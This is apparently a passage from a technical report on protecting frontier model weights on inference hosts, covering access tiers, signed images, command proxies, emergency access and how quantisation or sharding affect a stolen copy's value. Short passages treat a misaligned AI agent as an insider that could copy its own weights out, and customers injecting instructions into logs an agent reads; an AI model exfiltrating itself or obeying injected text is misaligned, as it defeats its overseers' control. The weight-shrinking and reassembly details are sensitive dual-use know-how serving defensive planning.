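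SL4 changes the host's isolation more than its staff's access. Weights stay in protected setups, and every connection to the outside passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only a simple interface for requesting inference. The software that checks accounts, opens documents and decodes images would then have to run outside the setup, so a flaw in it would no longer let an attacker run code beside the weights. RAND adds confidential computing (the use of hardware enclaves) and hardware limits on output. Neither one person nor two people together should be able to get physical access without further approval. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though a more specialised one might.

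For serving customers at SL5, RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant machines that banks and others use to apply a secret key without revealing it. Such a device would hold the weights and output only answers. RAND also raised the number of independent layers of defence from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. RAND allowed for public service at SL5 but left the engineering unsolved, whereas Thiergart and colleagues put only internal use inside the boundary.

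### Who is left of the 68

The 68 people who could obtain the weights at the example company were the eight in the checkpoint group and the 60 on-call engineers with root on every host. Twelve of the 60 were also release engineers. The table shows how many people could still obtain the weights under each answer, assuming that the split takes root away from all 60 and that two people must approve every software release.

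| Answer | Can obtain the weights alone | Can obtain them with a second person's approval | Engineers left to run the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier for hosts | 68 | Not needed | 60 |
| Same tier, with all 60 engineers admitted to it | 68, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Not needed | 60 |
| Same tier, within RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy weights | 20 | Not needed | 12 |
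| Split | 8 | 12 release engineers | 60, of whom 48 have no route to the weights |

Putting inference hosts in a lower tier than training storage leaves the company where it started, with eight names on the access list but 68 people able to reach the weights. Admitting everyone to the top tier holds all 68 to a higher standard but does not reduce their number. Keeping to RAND's limit of 20 leaves room only for the checkpoint group and the 12 release engineers, who must then cover all the on-call work. If that work has six specialities, as in the earlier illustration, each has only two engineers. Each engineer would be on call every second week, so few would stay long.

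The administrators of the login, storage, signing and key systems need to be added to every row. If there are six of them, and the split puts them under the same two-person rule as the release engineers, the chance that an attacker holds enough accounts to take the weights falls from about 50% to about 9%. This uses the earlier assumption of a 1% chance of theft per account per year. Nearly all of the 9% comes from the eight people in the checkpoint group, who can still act alone. If the company extended dual authorisation to the checkpoints, as the draft Standard would, the chance would be about 3%.

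Much of this gain comes from the second approval, which a company could also add under the single tier. The split itself lets 48 engineers stay on duty without counting towards the total. The calculation leaves out attacks that bypass accounts, such as a break-in through a customer's request. An attacker who compromises the shared login system could also collect several accounts in one operation.

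The access count should also include software agents. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out, although version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this threat. If the company gives on-call duties to an agent that runs on a model in the same fleet, root on a host would give that model access to its own weights. Under the split, the agent would have the same narrow rights as the 48 engineers. Under a lower tier, it would join the 68 people who have access to the weights.

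### A decision table by security level and model

RAND and the SL5 Task Force do not specify a tier for hosts in a public service, so the entries below are a judgement based on their requirements. The left column shows the level the company has set for its most capable models. The right column covers any model the company has not yet assessed or knows to be dangerous or valuable.

| Target level | Hosts for lower-risk models | Hosts for frontier and unassessed models |
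|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Lower tier | Split if the company can manage it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a lower tier could meet the level and still leave 60 people with the weights |
| SL3 | Lower tier, on separate machines with no rights over the frontier fleet | Split, with no direct reading of memory, two approvals for each release and no hardware shared with other organisations |
| SL4 | Lower tier, outside the protected setups | Split, with the hosts inside protected setups, request-handling software outside, and staff rules as strict as those for training storage |
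| SL5 | Outside the Weight Enclaves | Same tier as training, inside a Weight Enclave, for internal use. For public service, neither RAND nor the Task Force has a complete design |

Under the SL5 row, a company can either keep its most sensitive model for internal use or offer it to customers at SL4 and say openly that the copies serving customers have weaker protection than the training storage. Offering it at SL4 reduces the model's overall protection to that level, since a thief will take the easier copy.

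A new model belongs in the right column until someone has assessed it, and an older one may move to the left column once better models are freely available. Changing a model's column means moving it to different machines, because a host that serves models from both columns has to apply the stricter column's rules to all of them.

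## Running the fleet without standing access to hosts

The split between hosts and the systems that control them depends on engineers being able to repair a host without reading its memory. Traditionally, though, an on-call engineer who gets an alert logs in to the faulty machine over SSH (a program that opens a command line on a remote computer), looks for the cause and fixes it there. Any engineer on the rota may get the alert, so all of them have login access, which on an inference host gives them access to the weights.

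Google used to give engineers standing logins to its machines and has spent years removing them. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, gives the rule that replaced them. Every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by a person through an emergency route that leaves an audit record. Much of the talk concerns reliability. In one scenario, an engineer means to shut down a cluster that no customer is using, mistypes its name and stops a busy one. From a sample of Google's outage reports, the engineers estimated that the rule could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages within its scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. The 13% figure is Google's own and does not measure protection against theft.

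Their arithmetic on staffing applies more directly to weights. A healthy on-call rota takes 14 people, seven at each of two sites. Each site needs two people on duty at a time, with each person on duty a third of the time, plus one spare. A company with 100 services then gives 1,400 people dangerous access. If each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is under 1.4% for a single team and more than 75% for all 1,400. The example company, with six specialities, would need 84 on-call engineers instead of 60. If on-call engineers hold permanent logins, the 24 extra engineers can take the weights too. Removing those logins lets the company fill the rota without increasing the number of people who can take the weights.

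### Signed images and automatic replacement

A host image is the complete set of software that a machine starts from. In a fleet without standing logins, the release system builds each image from reviewed code and signs it. The host runs nothing else, and nobody can alter the image while the machine is running, so engineers can no longer install or edit software on a host. Google (2024) enforces this for most of its production software, so an employee cannot run a program or change its settings until a colleague has reviewed the code and configuration. Hardware can also attest to the image by signing a statement of the software that the host started.

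Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a stricter version, used on the servers that run AI models for the company's phones and computers. A separate security processor loads the list of permitted programs, and nobody can extend the list until the machine restarts. Programs also cannot generate new code as they run. Software for accelerators often compiles part of its code at start-up, so a developer that copied this rule would have to compile everything in advance for each type of chip.

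Small fixes take longer without standing access to hosts. An engineer with root can change one line on a host in a few minutes, while a new image has to go through review, building, testing and release, which may take hours. Going back to the previous image is much quicker, but Czapiński and Wolafka point out that signing does not stop an engineer from reinstalling an old version with a known security flaw. The release system therefore needs a list of withdrawn versions that no one can redeploy alone.

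A monitoring program handles most faulty hosts before anyone looks at them. When a host fails its self-test or answers slowly, the program drains it, meaning that the router sends it no new requests and the current ones finish. The program then restarts the host from the signed image, tests it and returns it to service, or marks it for a hardware technician if the fault comes back. Engineers no longer need permission to restart or reinstall hosts by hand, and repairs are faster because they don't wait for an on-call engineer.

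Automation can also do damage quickly. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend an independent safety check that other systems must call before changing anything. It can block the shutdown of a service that still has customer traffic, or prevent several systems from rebooting a large part of the fleet at once. They also recommend limiting the rate of change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad sensor reading marks 400 of the 2,000 hosts as faulty. With a limit of 20 replacements at a time, 99% of the fleet stays in service. If the 400 hosts really are faulty and each batch takes 20 minutes, the repair takes almost seven hours under that limit, so someone has to be able to raise it, preferably with a colleague's approval.

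If an attacker has broken into a host, rebuilding it also erases the evidence along with the intrusion. The monitoring program should save a fixed set of logs before each rebuild, and a run of unexplained failures should reach the security team as well as the on-call engineer.

### Approved commands instead of a shell

Some faults still need a person to fix them. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, explains why that person rarely needs a shell, the open-ended command line that SSH provides. A shell gives its user every function of the operating system, yet administrators mostly use it for a few well-defined jobs, such as installing a package, changing a setting or restarting a program. Each of those jobs can have its own command. One example in the chapter is an SSH account that can only deliver a new configuration file to a web server. A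 short script checks the file and restarts the server.

Engineers send commands from an approved list through a proxy, a program between them and the hosts that checks and records each request. On an inference host, the list might include restarting the serving program, running the hardware's self-test, reporting temperatures and memory errors, draining the host and ordering a rebuild. No command should accept a file name or memory address chosen by the engineer, because it could then be used to read the weights.

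Google lets harmless commands run immediately and requires a second person to approve risky ones. When a fault fits none of its written procedures, an engineer can submit any command, which runs after a colleague approves it. Commands on the approved list take seconds. Unlisted commands take far longer, because each result suggests the next step and so they have to be approved one at a time. If an investigation takes 20 of them and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals add an hour. Google accepts that this is impractical for the hardest faults, and a few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still have shell access, though it requires someone else's authorisation.

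Commands that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators cannot stop "composition attacks", which combine individually authorised operations to extract data. RAND's warning about a function that returns one weight at a time is a simple case. The proxy can slow these attacks by limiting how often an account may use a command and how much text each response contains, but somebody still has to examine the list of commands as a whole.

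The proxy's administrators could change the list or skip its checks. At Google, according to Czapiński and Wolafka, those administrators also work through a proxy and cannot act alone. In a fleet that holds weights, the proxy belongs in the top tier, along with the signing and release systems.

### Temporary access and the second approver

When commands are not enough, the engineer asks for just-in-time access. In Google's version, an engineer is eligible for a role but holds none of its rights until another authorised person approves a request. The grant lasts for a limited time, typically less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also refer to an emergency in progress. The need for a second person's approval resembles the SL5 draft's requirement of two people for operations on weights. Nearly a day is generous for work on one machine, since an hour on one named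 host would cover most repairs.

The drawback is that engineers have to wait for an approver. A rota like Google's has a second engineer on duty who can approve requests, and it may be daytime at the other site. A smaller developer with one engineer on call has to wake someone, which might take 15 minutes.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can refuse. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from a senior colleague standing at the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit a share of approvals. They also find that approvers understand much better what they are agreeing to when they see one narrow command than when they grant a whole role. Both people usually work on the same kind of company computer, so an attacker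 who can take over one may be able to take over the other. For very risky operations, Google adds a confirmation on a hardened phone. This protects against widespread compromise of the computers, but protecting against a dishonest engineer still requires the second person.

Whether temporary access exposes the weights depends on what is on the host when the session opens. The split left 48 engineers with no route to the weights. If an approved engineer can open a shell on a host that is still serving, those 48 could reach the weights the same way as the 12 release engineers, with one colleague's approval. To avoid this, the company can have the system drain the host, restart it without the model, delete the copy on its disk, and withdraw its service account's right to fetch files and keys before the engineer gets root.

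Engineers can examine most hardware, network and driver faults without the real model's weights on the host. For a fault that appears only under load, they can run a model of the same size and layout with random weights. It uses the same memory and does the same arithmetic, so many crashes and slowdowns should reappear. But its answers are meaningless, so it won't help with a fault that makes the real model's answers slightly worse.

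### Recordings, emergency access and the rebuild afterwards

Recording an engineer's session makes misuse easier to find without reducing the engineer's access rights or slowing repairs, though someone has to read the recordings. Google logs complete transcripts of emergency shell sessions and feeds the commands into software that looks for malicious behaviour, but it acknowledges that detection comes after the fact and that attackers can evade it. Barrett and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many recording tools and that even a full transcript can be hard to follow. Recording at the proxy is safer than recording on the host, where root may be able to switch it off. A transcript can contain customers' text or pieces of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the host.

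For break-glass access, Czapiński and Wolafka plan a separate fallback for each control that might fail. If the approval service is down, the engineer calls the team that runs it, or acts alone and gives a written reason, which should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the group that has direct access. For its most critical services, Google requires a colleague's approval even in an emergency, except in a lockout, when nobody can get in any other way. The SSH keys for that case are kept offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

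Engineers can no longer use emergency access from any desk at any time. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it further, to reliability engineers and, for some failures, to rooms with extra physical security. They also want the responsible teams to test it regularly. Fetching a key from a safe or travelling to such a room could add half an hour or more to an outage.

Every use of emergency access needs a review afterwards. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that go through the previous week's emergency access at their weekly meeting. Teammates know the work, so they notice when someone keeps opening a resource that their job doesn't require. A central team looks for patterns across the company, since an attacker may do only one odd thing in each team's systems. The reviews also improve the command list, because a task that needed emergency access should usually get its own command. Barrett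 and colleagues warn that unless teams take this work seriously, reviews become a formality and emergency access becomes routine. For an inference host, reviewers should also establish whether the host held weights during the session and how much data left it.

A host that someone has worked on by hand should not serve customers again until the system has rebuilt it. The rebuild prevents an engineer, or an attacker using the engineer's account, from leaving behind an altered program or a hidden login. It has to include the firmware, the software built into the hardware, because firmware survives a reinstallation of the operating system. Google does something similar when it moves machines between groups with different security requirements: it drains them, reboots them and runs its most thorough cleaning process, which checks the firmware. On Apple's servers, the security processor creates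 a new random encryption key for the data disk at every restart and never stores it, so anything written there before the restart becomes unreadable.

Loading the model takes up most of the time in a rebuild. A one-terabyte model takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. With the restart and tests, 20 minutes is a reasonable assumption for the whole rebuild.

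### Removing the emergency login altogether

Apple decided against break-glass (emergency) access for Private Cloud Compute. Its servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, and staff cannot add them to a running machine, even in an outage. Staff see only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance. Apple argues that a company can hardly enforce limits on privileged access while someone is using it. An administrator who backs up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data, and ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' logins to get this access.

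Apple's design is meant to protect users' data, and Apple does not present it as a defence of model weights. Having no shell protects both, because it keeps engineers from reading the memory that holds them. That leaves the power to read the memory with whoever signs new software. Apple limits that power by publishing its software images for researchers to inspect, and users' devices send data only to servers that prove they are running published software. Outsiders can therefore check Apple's claim more fully than they can check Google's internal controls. Google's account also covers its production services in general and does not give a level for the hosts that serve its AI models.

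Until recently, Apple's design ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a version on Google Cloud with Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors, which is much closer to the equipment that AI developers rent. The new version keeps the ban on privileged access, but Apple said it would reach full protections only gradually over a summer preview, so the announcement is more a commitment than a finished example. Neither Apple nor Google gives repair times, and an AI developer that changes its models and numerical code every few weeks may see stranger faults than Apple does.

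A developer can combine the two approaches by applying Apple's rule to every host that holds weights, so that nobody opens a shell there for any reason, and Google's rules to hosts that the system has cleared. The remaining difficult faults are those that appear only when the real model is running.

### Diagnostics that can carry weights

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were of that kind. Its limits on reading customers' conversations made the diagnosis harder, but Anthropic gave more weight to other causes. Its quality tests missed the problems users were reporting, and three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic did not estimate how many days the limits added to the diagnosis. The case therefore supports only the claim that engineers diagnose faults more slowly when they cannot see what went wrong.

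Anthropic's engineers reduced the most stubborn fault to a short standalone program that reproduced the error, and shared it with the engineers who had developed the faulty operation. This is encouraging because such a program does not need the model's weights. Anthropic also planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without giving up privacy. The same approach can protect weights too if the test runs beside the model and returns only a score.

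The usual tools for finding faults differ in how much they reveal. The rules in the last column are judgements modelled on Apple's list of permitted measurements.

| Diagnostic | Can it contain weights? | Rule for a host with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, error counts, response times | No | May leave the host |
| Logs | Only if a program prints values from memory | Fixed fields, no free text |
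| Profiler, which measures how long each step takes | Not if it records only times, but some also save the numbers being processed | Times only |
| Recorded inputs and outputs of one part of the model | Not directly, but with enough of them someone can calculate the weights | Stay on the host |
| Memory dump | Yes | Off, or analysed on the host and then deleted |

A well-known warning about memory dumps comes from an account that Microsoft later had to correct. In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read customers' email. That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to a crash in April 2021. According to this account, the crash produced a memory dump that wrongly included the key. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production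 network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and secret-scanning software missed the key. The attackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the theft, and called this the most probable mechanism.

In March 2024, Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought operational errors had let key material leave the secure environment, and that the attackers had reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigates major incidents, found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs of the key in a crash dump, as The Record reported, and could not show that it knew how the attackers had obtained it. The Board also criticised Microsoft for taking until March to correct the September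 account, according to TechTarget.

The incident shows that Microsoft's staff could move dumps out of its most protected network, though it does not prove that a dump leaked a key. Microsoft acknowledged that nothing prohibited such transfers at the time, and it now forbids them.

A dump from an inference host would be harder to clean than one from a signing system. A key is a short string with a recognisable form, and Microsoft still found limitations in its scanning tools. Weights are long runs of ordinary numbers, so a scanner has little to look for. The size of a dump gives some protection. In the earlier example, the dump of one accelerator would hold 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the model, and a transfer that large is easier to notice. It is safer never to let dumps leave the host. A program there extracts the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash, sends that out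 and deletes the rest. When the list does not explain the crash, engineers have to reproduce the crash on a cleared host with random weights, which could take hours or days.

### Software agents on call

An agent that runs on a language model can read an alert, choose a command, look at the result and try again, and the narrow commands described above suit this work. Google's engineers wrote their rules for ordinary automation, but most of them also apply to agents. Czapiński and Wolafka would let an automated system manage only the machines it is responsible for, with the same safety checks and rate limits as everything else. Barrett and colleagues show the risk of broader access. If a program logs in to every web server over SSH to deliver a file, anyone who steals its credentials controls all the servers, and a bug in the program can stop them all at once. They suggest that a separate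 system sign each file, so that a compromised delivery program cannot send a malicious one.

Czapiński and Wolafka argue that automation's mistakes are easier to fix than people's, because engineers correct a program once, whereas people keep joining and leaving the team. This is less true of an agent, because engineers can't trace a bad command to one faulty line and correct it, and the agent may choose differently next time. An agent also reads text that other people wrote, so if a log contains part of a customer's request, the customer may be able to insert instructions for the agent. This is another reason for logs with fixed fields.

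The agent may also be the insider threat that the SL5 draft warns about. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat. That is plausible for an on-call agent, because the controls that contain an engineer's stolen account would also contain the agent. However, they are warning about future systems, not reporting incidents in serving fleets.

On this reasoning, an on-call agent should have its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and rights over a few hosts at a time. It could read the permitted measurements, drain a host, order a rebuild and ask a person for help. Rolling back to an earlier approved release would need a person's agreement, because it affects the whole fleet. The agent should never have a shell on a host that holds weights, read memory dumps, edit the command list or ask for wider rights. A shell on a cleared host is less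 dangerous, but the agent should get one only on the same terms as an engineer.

An agent should not count as the second approver, even for another agent's request. Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share its errors and fall for the same trick. If approvals come too slowly, the company can add safe commands to the list of those that need no approval, which helps both people and agents.

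### A fault at 03:00

The example company has 2,000 hosts. On an average day, ten of them develop a fault. Automation can replace nine of these, and the tenth needs a person. All the times that follow are invented.

At 03:00 the tenth host starts returning errors, and the system drains it. If engineers have standing access, the on-call engineer needs five minutes to reach a laptop, 25 to log in and find the cause, and ten to repair the host in place, so it is serving customers again after 40 minutes.

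Without standing access, the engineer reads the permitted measurements through the proxy, which takes longer than looking around on the machine, say 35 minutes after the first five. If an approved command can deal with the fault, the engineer orders a rebuild and the host returns after 60 minutes in total. If not, the engineer requests a shell. Finding an approver and clearing the host take 15 minutes, the session 20 and the rebuild another 20, for a total of 95 minutes. Suppose that approved commands are enough in nine cases out of ten.

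| Arrangement | Minutes until the host serves again | Privileged sessions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access, engineers repair all ten faulty hosts by hand | 40 | 3,650 |
| Standing access, automation replaces nine | 40 | 365 |
| No standing access, automation replaces nine | 60, or 95 if the engineer needs a shell | About 37 |

Automatic replacement removes nine-tenths of the sessions, and a company can adopt it without changing anyone's access rights. Ending standing access removes nine-tenths of the rest, and in each of the 37 sessions that remain, an engineer reaches one host with no weights on it. With standing root, an engineer could open any of the 2,000 hosts with the weights loaded.

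The average repair takes about 64 minutes instead of 40, which adds roughly 143 lost host-hours a year out of 17.5 million. Customers would not notice one drained host, which is 0.05% of the fleet, but engineers would notice that 37 times a year, often at night, a second person has to handle a request. These figures depend heavily on the command list. If it solved only half of the cases, there would be about 183 sessions a year and the average repair would take 78 minutes.

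The lack of standing access delays recovery much more when a fault affects the whole fleet. If a new release makes every host return corrupted answers, an engineer with standing access could run a repair script on all 2,000 hosts within minutes, though a typing error in the script could take down the service. Without standing access, the engineer and an approver order a return to the previous release. If only the software has changed and the system updates a tenth of the fleet every five minutes, the last hosts recover after 50 minutes.

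If the weights have changed too, the company has to send 2,000 copies over its one-terabit link again, which takes almost four and a half hours. It can avoid the delay by leaving the previous weights, encrypted, on each host's disk for the first few days after a release, but this adds another 2,000 copies to its inventory. If the approval service fails on the same night, someone has to fetch the offline key before the repair can start. Teams should rehearse and time a repair under these conditions before the company withdraws the last permanent login.

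## Whether the serving format limits what an operator can take

Access rules limit how many people can reach a host that holds weights, but they do not make the copy on it less useful to a thief. Unlike a training checkpoint, that copy lacks the training state, usually stores the weights at lower precision, and is often split into parts laid out for one type of chip. A company can also serve a smaller model or mark each copy. If any of these changes made a stolen copy much less useful, the company could relax some of its rules for hosts.

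### How much smaller a serving copy is

Training programs commonly keep each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. They also keep two more 32-bit numbers per weight for the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight at every step. Serving needs only the weights and can store them with fewer bits. For a model with one trillion weights, the sizes are:

| Copy | Bytes per weight | Size | Compared with the checkpoint |
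|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint: 32-bit weights and optimiser state | 12 | 12 TB | |
| Serving copy at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | 6 times smaller |
| Serving copy at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB | 12 times smaller |
| Serving copy at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 24 times smaller |

Real files are somewhat larger because developers keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the 8-bit file of Qwen3.6-27B is 56% of the size of the 16-bit file rather than half. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), A.X K2 needs at least 646 GB of memory at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits.

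A smaller copy of the weights saves the company memory and money, but it also gives a thief less data to get past any limit on outgoing traffic.

### Missing optimiser state

The widely used optimiser Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The training program calculates a gradient at every step to determine which way and how strongly to change each weight. With common settings, it then multiplies the old average of gradients by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new gradient. For the squares, the multipliers are 0.999 and 0.001. The averages therefore reflect roughly the last ten and the last thousand steps. The 8 terabytes of averages describe only the most recent part of a long run, while the weights hold the result of the whole run.

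The model uses none of these numbers to answer a request. Someone who wants to train a stolen copy further can start a new optimiser with both averages at zero, and the averages will fill during the early steps. They could not continue the developer's run exactly, because that would also require the training data, the order in which the program read it and the schedule of step sizes. This limit matters most for an unfinished model, and a serving copy normally comes from a finished one.

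Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has shown how much one company can improve another's finished model. It started with Kimi K2.5, whose 1.04 trillion weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model on more code with the AdamW optimizer, then adjusted all the weights with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, which is based on its engineers' work, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work.

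Open-weight releases normally leave out the optimiser state, so Cursor probably had to create its own. Cursor's training job used GPUs in three regions, which few thieves could match. A shortage of chips and good training data would hold a thief back far more than the missing optimiser state.

### Lower precision

Quantisation reduces the precision of a model's weights. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so most formats also store a scale for each small block of weights. If the scale is 0.1 and the 4-bit numbers run from −8 to 7, the format stores a weight of 0.4371 as 4, which the host reads back as 0.4. Each result in the model is a sum of thousands of products, in which many of the rounding errors cancel out.

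At 8 bits, the loss in performance is usually too small to matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a range of rounding methods on models with seven to eight billion weights in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 73.8% on five tests at 16 bits and between 73.0% and 74.3% at 8 bits. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that 8-bit copies mostly stayed within 2.5% of full precision. But in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), an 8-bit copy of the small model Phi-2 lost 17% on a sentiment recognition test.

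The results at 4 bits depend much more on the method and the task. With 4-bit weights, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model averaged between 70.2% and 73.5%, but they found losses of 3% or more on reasoning tests. Most of the 4-bit methods in *Towards Green AI* lost substantial accuracy on most tasks. Larger models seem to fare better. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises more than 500,000 evaluations by Kurtic and colleagues on Llama models of up to 405 billion weights, in which 4-bit weights often did as well as 8-bit ones. At 4 bits, A.X K2 kept 99% of its 8-bit average over eleven tests.

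The same Llama model's averages fell as low as 64.4% when Zhang and colleagues rounded its activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates for each request, to 4 bits instead of 8. A thief can avoid this loss by calculating activations at 16 bits on their own machines, while the developer's customers have to accept whatever precision the service uses.

Short tests may understate how much quantization harms agents, which work through many steps and build on their earlier results. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can reach the same final accuracy while using their tools differently and failing in different ways. *NariQ* (2026) cites better results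 for the recent model Qwen3.8-27B, whose 4-bit version scored within 1.6 points of the 16-bit one on Terminal-Bench. A 3-bit version lost less than a point on a mathematics competition but fully solved only 63% as many tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software jobs.

Developers can avoid much of the loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's description of a model with one trillion weights, reports every benchmark result at 4 bits. The company applied the same technique to a newer model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that this model scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, compared with 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI made some of these measurements itself, but they suggest that a model with 4-bit weights can come close to the best commercial models.

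Low precision therefore offers a developer little protection against theft. The stolen weights are the same ones that serve customers, so the developer can't degrade them without degrading its own service. If it serves the model at 4 bits because customers hardly notice the difference, the stolen copy will also be nearly as good as the original.

### Training a rounded copy further

Rounding discards information that nobody can recover from the serving copy. In the earlier example, the weight 0.4371 became 0.4, and storing it in 16 bits again does not restore the missing digits. But the 16-bit format lets later training move the weight to finer values such as 0.4123. Moonshot AI tells users they can unpack its 4-bit files to 8 or 16 bits.

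Fine-tuning can leave the rounded weights unchanged. A common method called LoRA does this by training a much smaller set of additional numbers. Customers of Thinking Machines' training service, *Tinker*, can fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI published in 4 bits. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Tinker's general release in December of that year. Fireworks AI's advertisement *Make Kimi K3 Yours* offers LoRA training of that larger model in a private preview and calls it "a one-line change".

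There is less evidence on how good the results are. These services show that people can fine-tune models released at 4 bits, but not how the results compare with fine-tuning the 16-bit originals. Cursor's results don't settle this either, because although *GSQ* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as natively stored in 4 bits, Cursor may have had a more precise copy than the public one.

Researchers can also study a model's internal workings at low precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) investigates hidden calculations in 4-bit copies of two models, with 671 billion and one trillion weights. A thief could study a stolen serving copy the same way.

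### The smallest copy worth stealing

A thief may accept lower precision than the company's customers would. In *GSQ*, researchers rounded most of Kimi K2.5 from 4 bits to 2. The smaller model scored close to the original on one mathematics test and higher on another and on a coding test, but lower on difficult science questions. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, a volunteer's collection, offers copies of Kimi K2 Thinking from 544 GiB down to 219 GiB. Anyone who can run their own program on a machine that holds the weights could make a similar reduction, so a company that limits outgoing traffic should base the limit on the smallest copy that is still useful rather than the size of the file on the host.

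Size offers even less protection against someone who already has an earlier version. During reinforcement learning, Cursor sent updated weights to inference hosts in the United States and Europe after every training step, through a shared storage bucket. It sent only the changes, a handful of gigabytes for the whole model. The changes between two public releases would probably be larger, because the releases are many steps apart. Even so, a company that has lost one version should not count on the full size of the next one to slow the thief down. The company should also include any bucket that carries such updates in its inventory.

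### Division among accelerators and hosts

A company can divide a model among accelerators in two main ways. With tensor division, several accelerators each store a slice of the same layer, calculate their share of its result and combine the shares before starting the next layer. With pipeline division, each accelerator or host stores different layers and passes its results to the next one. Many large models also contain "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses only a few for each token, and the company can spread these over different accelerators.

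If all the parts are on one host, root on that host gives access to the whole model. If the example company instead divides its model over four hosts, its 2,000 hosts form 500 groups, and a person with root on one host can get only a quarter of the weights. But the 60 on-call engineers in the original arrangement have root on all 2,000 hosts. Each of them can copy all four quarters, from any groups, because every group holds the same model. They can then reassemble the quarters, which are files with a known order.

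Some incomplete copies of a model keep much of its value. *Kimi-K2.5 · REAP-50% + INT4 W4A16* describes a copy of Kimi K2.5 with half of its experts removed. It takes up 288 GB and keeps about 98% of the full model's average on a set of standard tests. This is an unreviewed result from one volunteer, kwanhee, who used a method to choose which experts to remove, so removing a random half would probably give a worse model. By contrast, a model missing a quarter of its layers would produce nonsense until the thief trained replacements.

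Lower precision can also let a model divided across several accelerators or hosts fit on one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* describes a model with 70 billion weights that needs two 80 GB accelerators at 16 bits but only one at 4 bits. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, another volunteer release, fits the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on a single host with eight accelerators. Even without this reduction, thieves need little equipment to run a divided model. InfoQ (2025) reported that an engineer ran Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple desktop computers with pipeline division, at about 15 tokens per second.

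Splitting the weights across hosts would limit operators only if the company also split their access rights. Each engineer could look after hosts that hold one quarter of the weights, and each quarter could have its own files, service account and decryption key. Taking the whole model would then require four engineers, one from each quarter, to work together. With a healthy rota of 14 people per quarter, each speciality would need 56 engineers instead of 14. The release engineers and the administrators of the login system would still have access to all four quarters.

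Splitting the model across hosts hinders an outside attacker more than it hinders an operator. If only one host in each group processes customers' requests, an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can reach only a quarter of the model, provided that the host cannot fetch the other parts or log in to its neighbours. This adds little overhead when the model has to run on several hosts anyway.

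### Compiled layouts

Serving software often rearranges the weights to suit a chip, for example by changing their order, merging several layers into one block or packing two 4-bit numbers into each byte. A compiler may also turn the model's calculations into a program that runs only on that chip. A thief who copies only the weight files could have trouble reading them, and a copy prepared for Google's chips won't run directly on Nvidia's.

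A host that serves weights in a rearranged layout needs a program that can read that layout, so whoever can copy the weights can usually copy the program too. The rearranged file contains the same numbers, and the company's performance engineers know their order because they designed it. An outsider would have to work out the order, perhaps by running the program on known inputs and comparing the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for defences against reverse-engineering a deployed model, which implies that they don't consider the serving format a sufficient defence.

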